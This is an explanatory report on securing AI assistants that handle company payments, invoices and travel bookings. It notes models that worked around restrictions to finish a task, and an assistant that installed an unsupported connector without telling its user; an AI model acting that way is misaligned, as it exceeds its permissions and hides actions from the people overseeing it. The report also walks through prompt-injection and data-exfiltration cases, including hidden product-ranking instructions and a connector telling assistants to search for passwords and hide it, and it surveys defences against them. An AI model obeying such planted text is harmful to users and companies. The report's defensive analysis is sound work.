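Finally, somebody has to decide which data to trust. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so transaction descriptions were untrusted but amounts were trusted. In one task, the user had asked the assistant to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The assistant judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description. This complied with the policy, but anyone who can send money to an account can choose the amount. A finance department should ask who can write in each field, including numeric fields.

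### Blocking the ways out

Controls on outgoing data limit theft even when the assistant has followed an injected instruction. The formula in Ramp's spreadsheet sent out confidential figures by loading an image from an outside address, and the application can refuse to load such images. A spreadsheet assistant can insert its results as plain values, or the program can block any formula that makes a network request. The company can also restrict the assistant to a list of approved web addresses.

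Willison has collected several cases in which such lists failed. Superhuman, an email application, allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. An injected instruction could therefore submit the contents of dozens of emails, including financial ones, to an attacker's form. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, could contact only certain addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's service for developers. PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make the assistant upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Both addresses belonged to reputable companies, but outsiders could also store data there.

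A different gap in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let it email its own user without approval. Although the message stayed inside the company, it could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening it could send the attacker links for downloading the user's files.

Anthropic tried a stricter rule for Claude's web tool, which could open only addresses the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used a chain of those page links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

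An accounts payable assistant needs few outside addresses, so its list can be very short or empty. It may still need email, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that an injected instruction can then make it send sensitive data in a plausible message. Labels help here because they record who may read each value. In the example company, the system could let the assistant email the cleaning firm about the firm's own invoice but block the message if it contains another supplier's bank details. None of these controls would stop a false payment or a misleading summary.

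### What the designs cost in ordinary work

The main objection to these designs is that they make assistants less useful, and the researchers' own figures support it. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack in Costa and colleagues' tests. The middle column shows results under the strict rule that marks the whole conversation as untrusted.

| Tasks | No protection | Strict rule | FIDES with checks |
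|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With FIDES, the assistant could do some of the banking work that the strict rule had blocked, but it still lost almost half of what it could do unprotected. It did worse on travel than under the strict rule because GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden values. With o1, a stronger but also dated reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks.

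More recent tests also suggest that CaMeL reduces task completion less for better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping labels attached between assistants lowered completion for those two by less than one additional point. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an assistant couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned nearby ones, and the program continued without detecting the error. A payment system could similarly use last month's invoice instead of the one requested.

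Strict rules can also block legitimate payments. Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 without an attacker. CaMeL completed six tasks and CaMeLoT completed seven. Both systems blocked the same six other tasks.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller drop in completed tasks. Just before each tool call, its system checks where the call's values came from and whether the user's request authorised the effect, including limits on budget and time. It doesn't fix a plan in advance. Across eight benchmarks, the system completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected assistant. It also had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14.

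However, Li and colleagues' mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested, which can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, or repair a call and run it without a final check. An adaptive attacker failed in all 30 attempts to make it exceed the user's authority, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. PACE may show that these checks can add little overhead, but a company can't assume it would get both the low overhead and the guarantee.

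The banking results may overstate how much useful work an accounts payable department would lose. Many of the tasks that FIDES blocked asked the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. AgentDojo's simulated bank also has no supplier master file, so the bill may be the only source for a payee's account. A company with such a file can look up the account there and check many of the amounts against purchase orders, so it should have to refuse fewer genuine payments. Nobody has tested this on a real accounting system.

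These designs can restore some of the flexibility that narrow permissions remove. The example company's restricted tools don't let the clerk move 40 invoices to a new budget code. With CaMeL, the planning model could write a program that changes the budget code on each invoice without reading any supplier's text. The company could then let the assistant use a more general editing tool, because the interpreter would check that the new budget code came from the clerk.

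## How can payment powers be misused, and what limits the loss?

A spending limit can prevent some wrong payments by an AI assistant, but it does nothing about others, such as a transfer to a criminal's account in a real supplier's name.

### Six routes to a wrong payment

In the example company, a criminal could get the cleaning firm's account number replaced in the supplier master file and receive the payments meant for the firm until someone noticed.

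A false invoice is a bill for money the company doesn't owe. Someone may bill for work nobody did, or send a real invoice twice with a slightly different number, such as "INV-1047" and later "1047". A clerk might remember the first copy, but an assistant that starts a new session for each document won't, so the accounting system has to detect the duplicate.

An assistant can also stay within every limit and still buy something nobody wanted, such as the $3 licence in Zscaler's test or a room at a hotel that hid instructions in its description.

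Splitting a payment can also get around an approval threshold. If payments above $5,000 need a manager's approval, three payments of $4,000 move $12,000 without it. An attacker or a dishonest employee can request the split. An assistant might do it unprompted, since Anthropic has found cases in which its models worked around a restriction to finish a task.

Employees can misuse an assistant through ordinary requests. A clerk might ask it to book a weekend away as a client visit, or to draft a payment to a company her brother owns. These requests come from an authorised user and contain no hidden text, so a filter for injected instructions won't catch them.

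Some wrong payments are plain errors. The assistant may misread €4,800 as €48,000, or pay a euro invoice in dollars. It may also pay twice if the connection drops before a confirmation arrives and it tries again. Engineers prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so the payment system recognises the second request as a repeat. The accounting system should generate the reference, because the assistant might make up a new one when it retries.

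### What deceived people already cost

Companies and the public report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from business email compromise at about $3.05 billion for the year, second only to losses from investment fraud.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
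| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

These losses came mostly from deceived people. Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30.3 million, or about 1% of the money. The true share is probably higher, because victims can't always tell that a criminal used AI. In the FBI's examples, criminals use AI to write official-sounding emails or clone a voice, so the victim is still a person. The FBI has no separate category for payments made by a company's own deceived assistant.

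The total includes losses by individuals as well as companies, such as home buyers who sent money to someone posing as their lawyer. People aged 60 or over reported $568 million of the losses. The total leaves out losses that victims didn't report.

CyberScoop reports that wire transfers made up the bulk of this fraud, so a limit on a company card would not have prevented most of it.

Victims who report quickly may get some of the money back. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds, and in 2025 it acted in 3,900 cases across all types of fraud. Criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion in those cases, and banks froze 58% of it. That rate covers only the cases the team took up, and the frozen money has not necessarily been returned to victims.

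Recovering a stolen payment can depend on luck as well as speed. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI team had flagged the same account a month earlier in a different case, so the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the city's bank was able to recall it. If the criminals had used a new account, the city would have had to discover the fraud on its own.

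### Which control stops which route

The table pairs each route with the control most likely to stop it.

| Route | Control most likely to stop it | How a payment can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Changed supplier bank account | Out-of-band check of the new details | The employee calls a number given in the fraudulent message |
| False or duplicate invoice | Three-way match that marks each order as billed | The bill is for a service with no record of receipt |
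| Purchase outside its purpose | Virtual card for one merchant and one trip | The merchant is the one that steered the assistant |
| Payments split to stay under a threshold | Limit on the total over a period | The payments go to several suppliers or come from several cards |
| Misuse by an employee | Approval by a second person | The second person relies on the first one's explanation |
| Plain error | Comparison with the order, and a unique payment reference | There is no order to compare |

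A virtual card is useful because the card issuer enforces its limits. The issuer checks the merchant, amount and date of each charge against the card's settings and refuses any charge that doesn't fit. Text that deceives the assistant doesn't affect this check. For the employee's trip to Madrid, the example company could issue a card that works only at her hotel, up to $800, until the day after she leaves.

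A card with loose settings gives much less protection. If it works at any hotel, it also works at the one that hid instructions in its description. If each purchase is capped at $500 but the total is not, 20 purchases can cost $10,000. The assistant must also be unable to raise the cap or issue itself another card. Settings can also be too tight. Hotels often charge for extras or hold a deposit, so a card that covers only the room price may be declined at check-in.

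An approved-payee list allows payments only to suppliers the company has already accepted, which prevents payment of bills from invented suppliers. If the list contains only names, a criminal can still substitute their own account for an approved supplier's. Each entry therefore needs an account number, and the assistant must not be able to edit the list.

The three-way match catches invoices for goods the company never ordered or received. It catches a duplicate invoice only if the system marks the order as billed after the first one. Otherwise the duplicate matches the same order and delivery record as the first. For services, the person who ordered the work has to confirm that the supplier did it.

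The most important control on a changed bank account is the out-of-band check, usually a call to the supplier on a number already on file. An employee should look up that number in the master file herself, because an assistant that has read the fraudulent message might give her the fraudster's number. In the near-miss that OnlyCFO described, the fraudster had supplied a phone number for the verification call. A fraudster might also change the supplier's phone number first and the bank account a month later, so the company should verify changes to contact details too.

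The employee should make the call herself rather than accept an incoming one. The FBI notes that criminals can use cloned voices to request wire payments, so a familiar voice on an incoming call is weak evidence of who is calling.

Bank name-matching services, such as Confirmation of Payee in Britain, compare the payee's name with the account holder's name and warn the payer if they differ. This would catch a payment meant for the cleaning firm but addressed to a private person's account. The name has to come from the master file, because if the assistant copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, the criminal can make sure they match. A system that tracks the origin of each value can enforce this rule. Even then, a criminal may have opened an account under a name very close to the supplier's.

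A delay before the company pays a new or changed account gives people time to discover a fraud. Suppose the accounting system holds the first payment for five working days and notifies the supplier's existing contact of the change. A supplier that didn't request the change can object during that time. If nobody sends the notice or checks the account, the delay only postpones the loss. Delays also make some genuine payments late, so staff should be able to release a payment early once they have confirmed the account with the supplier by phone.

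To stop split payments, the company should apply its thresholds to totals. The accounting system can add up everything it has paid or drafted for one supplier over 30 days and require approval once the sum passes $5,000. In the earlier example, the second payment of $4,000 would need approval. Someone who controls two approved suppliers could still divide the money between them.

Employee misuse is the hardest kind to prevent with fixed rules, because the employee may know all of them. It usually takes a second person to notice that an employee has made up a client visit, and whether they notice depends on how carefully they check.

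### Company cards for assistants

In 2026, financial technology companies began introducing corporate cards meant for AI systems. PYMNTS reports that the cards let assistants buy supplies, book travel and pay vendors without an employee entering payment details for each purchase. Companies control the cards through spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies.

Virtual cards for employees already have similar limits, but a separate card for the assistant makes its purchases easier to review because they appear on their own statement. The company can also freeze the assistant's card while travellers continue to use theirs.

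The approval policy largely determines how much freedom such a card gives. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in automated commerce, distinguish four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommends | Take every action |
| Supervised | Carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits | Approve exceptions |
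| Delegated | Carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy | Review periodically |
| Fully autonomous | Manages the whole operation | Set goals and general constraints |

A card limited to $200 at one stationery shop, with a manager approving anything else, would be supervised. A card that most shops accept, with a limit of $5,000 a day and a weekly review by a person, would be delegated, even if both cards came from the same company. Buyers should find out whether a card's limits apply to each purchase or to the total, and whether the assistant can request a higher limit.

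Finance chiefs seem cautious about giving AI more control over money. According to PYMNTS, 52% would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or the timing of payments, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. These answers concern large financial decisions, so they are weak evidence of attitudes to small card purchases.

### A capped card and a changed bank account

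Suppose the example company gives its assistant the $5,000-a-day card and reviews the charges every week. If an attacker takes control just after a review and spends the full $5,000 every day, the company can lose 7 × $5,000 = $35,000 before the next review.

The company also pays one supplier $48,000 a month by bank transfer, and a criminal gets the bank details on file for that supplier changed. If two payments go out before anyone notices, the company loses $96,000. The card cap doesn't limit this loss because the payments don't go through the card.

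| Situation | Calculation | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Card reviewed weekly | 7 × $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Card reviewed daily | 1 × $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Changed account noticed after two payments | 2 × $48,000 | $96,000 |
| Changed account noticed after one payment | 1 × $48,000 | $48,000 |
| First payment held until a call exposes the fraud | 0 × $48,000 | $0 |

A company could plausibly lose two payments, because a supplier may wait a few weeks before asking about an overdue invoice, and by then the next payment may have gone out.

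The card figure is a maximum that an attacker would struggle to reach. He would have to spend the full cap every day, weekends included, at merchants the card accepts, and then turn the purchases into something of value to him. The bank transfer figure is closer to what the company would lose, because its own accounting system sends the full amount on schedule.

The loss also grows with the number of suppliers affected. If one injected instruction changed the bank details of ten suppliers of this size, a single monthly payment run would send $480,000 to the criminal. Even without a tool for making payments, an assistant that can edit the master file is therefore much more dangerous than one with a capped card.

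The company might recover part of the $96,000, but it shouldn't expect to freeze 58% of it. The first payment would have left a month before anyone reported it, so the criminal would have had plenty of time to move the money.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

A card limit caps how much an assistant can spend but doesn't show what the employee wanted it to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to prove this with mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorised an assistant to buy or pay. The first version had three, for the user's request, the final basket and the payment. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

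Eco, a payments company, dates version 0.2 of the specification to April 2026. Work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its login standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates, both digitally signed. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers how much she pays and to whom. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the mandate, and others can then check that the holder of that key signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

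Suppose the employee is booking her hotel in Madrid and is present to approve the purchase:

1. The assistant chooses a room, and the hotel signs a checkout, which records the room, dates and price.
2. The assistant selects a payment method held by a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and prepares the contents of both mandates.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the employee the purchase. This is a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved. She approves with a fingerprint, for example, and the software signs both mandates with her key.
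4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card details and is valid only for this purchase.
5. The hotel checks that the checkout mandate matches the booking it signed. Its payment processor checks the payment mandate before it takes the money.
6. The hotel and the processor send back signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the hotel's checkout. If someone changes the price, the hash no longer matches. For the same reason, someone who steals the signed payment mandate can't use it for a different purchase.

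If the employee wants the assistant to book later, when the price falls, she signs "open" mandates. These set limits, such as on the merchant, items, amount and date, and name the assistant's key. When the assistant finds a suitable room, it uses that key to sign "closed" mandates for the booking and presents them with the open ones. The hotel and the credential provider check that the booking fits her limits, and they must treat any limit they don't recognise as a failure.

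| Mandate | Signed with | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout mandate, user present | The user's key | To the merchant: she approved this purchase |
| Closed payment mandate, user present | The user's key | To the credential provider, card network and payment processor: she approved this amount for this payee |
| Open mandates | The user's key | To the same parties: she approved these limits and this assistant |
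| Closed mandates, user absent | The assistant's key | To the same parties: the authorised assistant chose this purchase |

AP2 also lets the assistant's provider sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves only that the provider vouches for the user's consent, so the merchant has to trust the provider.

AP2 suits travel bookings better than supplier invoices. Its initial version supported cards and similar methods, with bank transfers planned for later. A payment mandate identifies the payee by a reference number, a name and sometimes a website, so a valid mandate to pay a cleaning firm wouldn't show that the bank account being paid belongs to that firm.

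### A valid signature on the wrong product

An attacker can influence the assistant's choice before anyone signs, without tampering with the signatures. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Whispers of Wealth* on a working shopping system they built with the first version of AP2. It consisted of a shopping assistant, a merchant, a payment processor and a credential provider, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. All the data was synthetic, and the user was present to approve each step. Every test started with the same request for new outdoor basketball shoes.

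In the first attack, a dishonest merchant's product description contained hidden instructions to rank the product first. The assistant ranked that product first in all ten trials, whereas in ten trials without the attack, the assistant ranked products by how well they fit the request. In six of the trials with the attack, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fit the request, so the effect of the instructions was less clear.

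If the user accepts the first suggestion, she signs valid mandates for a product that the merchant chose. The signatures prove that she approved the purchase but don't show why the assistant recommended it.

However, Debi and colleagues measured rankings, not completed purchases. The user would still see the product before signing and might reject it. They didn't measure how often users would notice, and someone who uses an assistant to avoid comparing products may not look closely. They also tested only one model and one request. The attack worked very reliably on their system, succeeding in all ten trials, but newer models might resist it better.

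In the second attack, a dishonest user typed requests for other customers' stored data. The system exposed that data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to access it in three more. With so few trials, the true exposure rate could be from about 3% to 56%. In one failure, the system accepted the attacker's claim to be a different user and retrieved that person's data without checking again. Tenable's travel assistant had a similar weakness, and the same ownership check on the server would address both.

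### What version 0.2 changes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* now assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. Version 0.2 treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to perform all security checks, even when a merchant or credential provider uses a language model. If developers follow this rule, a persuasive message can't cause a credential provider to skip checking a mandate.

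The designers rely on the user's limits to contain the damage from manipulated product choices. Suppose the user signs an open mandate for either of two shoe models from one shop, up to $200. If hidden text leads the assistant to choose a third model, the purchase fails the item check. If she limits only the shop and the price, the unwanted shoes pass, but she loses no more than $200 on them. Version 0.2 therefore limits the loss from the first attack without preventing it. This conclusion is based on the design, and Debi and colleagues' results don't measure how well the limits work.

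The item check can't be relied on in this attack because the dishonest merchant is the one who performs it. The credential provider normally receives only the payment mandate, which contains the payee and amount but not the items, so it would see nothing wrong. The signed records could still help the user prove her case in a dispute.

The assistant also drafts the limits that the user signs. If hidden text has already influenced the assistant, it could propose a higher maximum or add a merchant. The trusted surface shows the user these terms accurately, but she has to notice that they are too permissive.

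Another rule is meant to stop an assistant from using one open mandate for several purchases. The assistant must not sign a second purchase until it receives a signed rejection of the first. This rule relies on the assistant to comply, even though AP2's designers treat it as a potential attacker. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. For mandates that allow repeated purchases, a budget limit is stronger because whoever checks it has to keep a running total.

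Developers can also get the units of a limit wrong. The documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, and in one sample mandate a $200 limit appears as 20000. Another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a program read 20000 as dollars, the user's $200 limit would become $20,000.

AP2 may also be hard to use for now. Mao and colleagues described it as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026, and the sample programs on AP2's site use mock payment providers. The example company will probably still have to rely on its card's limits when its assistant books a hotel.

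## What risks do connections to suppliers and outside software add?

One business trip can involve six or more organisations, and the traveller's employer may have contracts with only two or three. Any of these six or more organisations can leak data, change its software or fail during a purchase, even when the assistant does what the employee asked.

### Who handles one booking

When the example company's employee asks for her trip to Madrid, the request goes through the connector to the travel and expense platform, which passes it to the company's travel agency. The agency usually reserves the flight through a global distribution system, a shared network that connects agencies with airlines and hotels. The largest are Amadeus, Sabre and Travelport. Some airlines and hotels also offer links that bypass these networks.

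The reservation creates a passenger name record, which holds the traveller's name, flights and contact details, and sometimes passport and payment details. The agency, the distribution system and the airline may each keep a copy. The table shows a typical arrangement, though contracts and products differ.

| Party | What it sees | What it usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The employee's request and everything the connector returns | The conversation, for a period set by contract |
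| Connector's operator | Requests, results and the access token | Tokens, and often a log of requests |
| Travel and expense platform | The whole trip and the traveller's profile | Itineraries, approvals and receipts, often passport and loyalty numbers |
| Travel agency | The trip, the profile and the payment card | Booking records, profiles, and card details or a code that stands in for them |
| Distribution system | The reservation | The passenger name record |
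| Airline or hotel | Its own part of the trip | The booking and payment record, and passport details where the law requires them |

The assistant rarely needs a passport or card number. The platform can add both from the stored profile after the request leaves the connector, so the first two parties in the table never receive them. The company should check what the connector's "read profile" tool returns, because some of these tools return the whole profile.

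An itinerary is sensitive even without those numbers. It shows where a director will sleep on a given night, and a fraudster could learn from it when the treasurer will be on a plane and unable to answer a call about an urgent payment.

### When someone compromises a link

The table lists documented cases from 2025 and 2026. All involved types of connection that finance and travel departments also use, though none involved a travel booking system.

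| Case | What went wrong | The assistant's part |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | An email connector secretly copied messages to an outsider | It called the tool normally |
| Deadbugz, August 2026 | A connector changed its tool descriptions after use began | The new text was meant to steer it |
| Asana, May to June 2025 | A hosted connector could show one customer's data to another | It could have received and displayed the data |
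| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | A thief used stolen access tokens | None |
| Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026 | An attacker got into a company through an employee's AI tool | None |
| Klue, June 2026 | A thief used stolen access tokens | None |

Only the Deadbugz attack relied on the assistant making a bad decision. A model that resisted every injected instruction would have made no difference in the other five.

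### Malicious connectors

Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated emails such as receipts. Its *Security Alert* describes how an impostor published a connector called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of ready-made code. The impostor released 15 clean versions, then added code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. The security company Koi discovered the change and found that it took a single line of code.

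An assistant that asked this connector to send an email would have received confirmation that the email was sent, with no sign of the extra copy. If the example company had used the connector to email suppliers about invoices, the impostor would have collected the names, amounts and due dates that a criminal needs to forge a convincing invoice.

The damage is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the connector, based on 1,500 downloads a week and assuming a fifth were in active use. Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. The developer uploaded the connector on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), although Koi describes it as having slowly earned trust. A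 company that waits a few weeks before adopting any new connector would probably have avoided this one. Companies that had already installed it had to remove it themselves, since deleting a package from npm doesn't delete the copies on users' computers.

A connector can also do harm before the assistant calls any of its tools. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes connectors that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. Before the first tool call, they launched data-stealing software and a clipboard hijacker on Windows computers, so asking the employee to approve each call would not have prevented the launch.

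This is possible because a local connector is a program that runs on the employee's own computer. The company OX Security argues that the official MCP software increases the danger. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX found the software runs whatever command it receives for starting a local connector, even if no connector starts. Anthropic, which created MCP, does not accept that this is a vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. Either way, a company should treat a local connector like any other program and let only its IT staff install one.

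A listing in a connector marketplace offers little protection. OX submitted a harmless test connector to 11 marketplaces and nine accepted it, according to Xakep's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026).

Employees shouldn't leave the choice to the assistant either. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on a study by the security company Glow of sessions where programmers' assistants had installed or suggested abandoned connectors. In 98% of these sessions, the assistant appeared to have taken the connector's name from its training data. In one, it looked up the connector, found that its makers no longer supported it, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Because Glow reviewed only these sessions, its figures don't show how often assistants make this mistake.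 Glow found serious flaws in some of the connectors but no sign that criminals had used them.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A model selects which tool to call based partly on the descriptions the connector supplies. If the connector's operator rewrites a description after the company has approved it, the new text goes straight into the model's input.

Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, describes an attempt to exploit this that the company Pillar Security found in August. The connector's stated purpose was to format and summarise text, and it did both properly for the first three tool calls, so a reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen nothing wrong. After those calls, it returned descriptions containing instructions for the assistant to search the user's computer for passwords and access keys and to hide the search from the user.

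The attacker tried to spread the connector by proposing changes to 23 public software projects within 74 minutes. None had merged the changes when Pillar checked, and Pillar reported no victims. The case shows that someone built and distributed the attack, but not that any assistant obeyed it.

Connectors change so often for innocent reasons that a malicious change is hard to notice. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 connectors in the public MCP registry in August. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In most of these, only the general description had changed, which may be harmless. More seriously, 370 had moved to a different host, and neither the registry nor MCP notifies companies that have already installed them. Kraishan thinks most moves were routine, but a customer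 can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

His scan of the source code of 14,353 connectors found no openly malicious tool descriptions. The scan looked for known patterns, so it would miss disguised text. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check whether they have changed.

The usual defence is to pin the connector, which means fixing the exact version the company uses. Pinning a clean version of postmark-mcp would have protected a company, but the defence has two gaps. First, a connector relies on other packages, which the company has to pin too. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Corelight, pinned connectors silently downloaded new versions of those packages. Second, a connector may get its answers from an online service whose operator can change it at any time.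 *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same requests to 16 connectors over several weeks and found seven tools whose behaviour had changed, although every recorded version number stayed the same. At least one of these changes was to be expected, because the tool reports current conditions.

Fogel recommends that the assistant's application compute a short code, called a fingerprint, from each tool's description and store it when the tool is approved. If the fingerprint later changes, the application should block the tool until someone has read the new description. This check would have caught Deadbugz at the fourth call, but it would not have caught postmark-mcp if the impostor changed only the program code.

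### A connector that mixes customers' data

Many vendors run the connector themselves, as a service that all their customers share. The company then has no software to install or version to pin, but it depends on the vendor to keep each customer's data separate.

Asana, which makes project management software, released such a connector on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have let users see other organisations' projects and tasks (UpGuard, 2025). No attacker was involved, and Asana had no sign that anyone had viewed another customer's data. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025).

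Asana took the connector offline for nearly two weeks. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana notified them on 16 June, 12 days after finding the bug, and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. Deleting it all is difficult when customers use an assistant, because the assistant may have mixed another company's figures into a summary that an employee has already sent to colleagues.

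A customer could have reduced what this bug exposed by connecting fewer projects, but it could not have prevented the bug by limiting its own permissions.

### Stolen access tokens

The operator of a connection often stores access tokens for all its customers, which makes it an attractive target. A thief with a valid token doesn't need a password, and a second login step, such as a code sent by phone, doesn't stop the thief because using a token doesn't require logging in.

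Customers of Drift, Salesloft's sales chat product, connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own clients. Larsen, Lin and colleagues found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that a thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August 2025, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Vendors and reporters describe Drift as an AI assistant, but the thief used only its tokens.

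Klue, which sells information about business competitors, had a similar theft in June 2026. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that more than a dozen organisations, including the password manager LastPass, confirmed they were affected. According to Datadog Security Labs, the thief got in with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never retired. Klue noticed the intrusion on 12 June, a day after it began, and revoked all customers' tokens on 13 June. The thief still had time to export data in bulk, so even a vendor's fast response may come too late.

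In the third case, the company may not have known about the connection. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, traced a breach to Context.ai, a small AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker went from that tool to the employee's Google account, then to the employee's Vercel account, and finally to settings that held some customers' passwords and keys. Context.ai said Vercel was not its customer (The Hacker News, 2026), so a review of Vercel's supplier contracts would not have found the tool.

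Old connections accumulate because an outside application's permission can outlast a password change or the employee's departure. *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a Material Security survey in which 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor these permissions at scale and 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets. Material Security has a commercial interest in the problem, but the thefts at Drift and Klue show that the risk is real.

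### Stale fares and outages

Connections can also cause errors without an attack. An airline can change a fare between the search and the purchase, especially if the assistant waits an hour for the employee to choose. If the employee accepts a $900 fare that has since risen to $1,040, and the travel policy allows $1,200, the purchase passes the policy check and she gets a ticket at a price she never saw. The platform should check the current price just before buying and stop if it is higher than the fare she accepted.

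If a connector returns an empty list instead of an error during an outage, the assistant may wrongly tell an employee that there are no flights on Tuesday. It may also try to finish the task another way, such as buying from a public website, so the company should not give a booking assistant a general browser or a payment card that works anywhere.

Some connectors disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 connectors on the public internet (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. The pattern suggests that developers had set up many of them only for temporary use, so the figure is weak evidence about a large travel vendor's connector. But it is a good reason not to build a payment process on a connector whose operator hasn't promised to keep it running.

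### One ticket, bought three times

The most expensive of these failures is a purchase that succeeds without the assistant finding out. Suppose the assistant requests a $900 ticket and the airline issues it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The assistant sees only that the request timed out, so it tries again. It doesn't receive the second reply either, and gets an answer on the third attempt.

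| Request | Total cost without an identifier | Total cost with an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| First, reply lost | $900 | $900 |
| Second, reply lost | $1,800 | $900 |
| Third, reply received | $2,700 | $900 |

The assistant then reports one booking. The company has spent $1,800 on two other tickets that nobody will use, and they appear only on the card statement.

A booking request that times out may not have reached the airline, so without a retry the employee could be left with no ticket. As with repeated payments, a unique reference, called an idempotency key, prevents duplicates. When the airline receives a key it has already recorded, it returns the existing ticket instead of issuing a new one.

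The travel platform, not the model, should create the key when the employee confirms the trip and save it before sending anything. The key should identify the employee's decision rather than the flight, because two colleagues may need the same flight and one person may have a valid reason to buy a seat for a guest.

Every system in the booking chain has to pass the key on or have an equivalent check. If the platform recognises the key but the agency drops it, a timeout between the agency and the airline can still produce a second ticket. Retries can also multiply. If the assistant tries three times and the connector makes three attempts each time, the airline can receive nine requests.

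For suppliers that don't accept such keys, the platform should search for an existing booking under the traveller's name before it tries again, and pass the problem to a person if the result is unclear. A new booking may take some time to appear in the search, so an immediate check can miss it. The company can also issue a virtual card for one purchase of up to $950, which would make a second charge fail even if the other checks missed the duplicate.

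### Terms that restrict assistants

A working connection may still break the supplier's terms. Many airline, hotel and shopping websites forbid automated access, and an assistant that operates a browser in an employee's name may count as automated. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. Amazon complained that the assistant hid that it was automated, while Perplexity argued that customers may choose software to act for them. A company that relies on such a tool for purchasing could suddenly lose access if the supplier blocks it.

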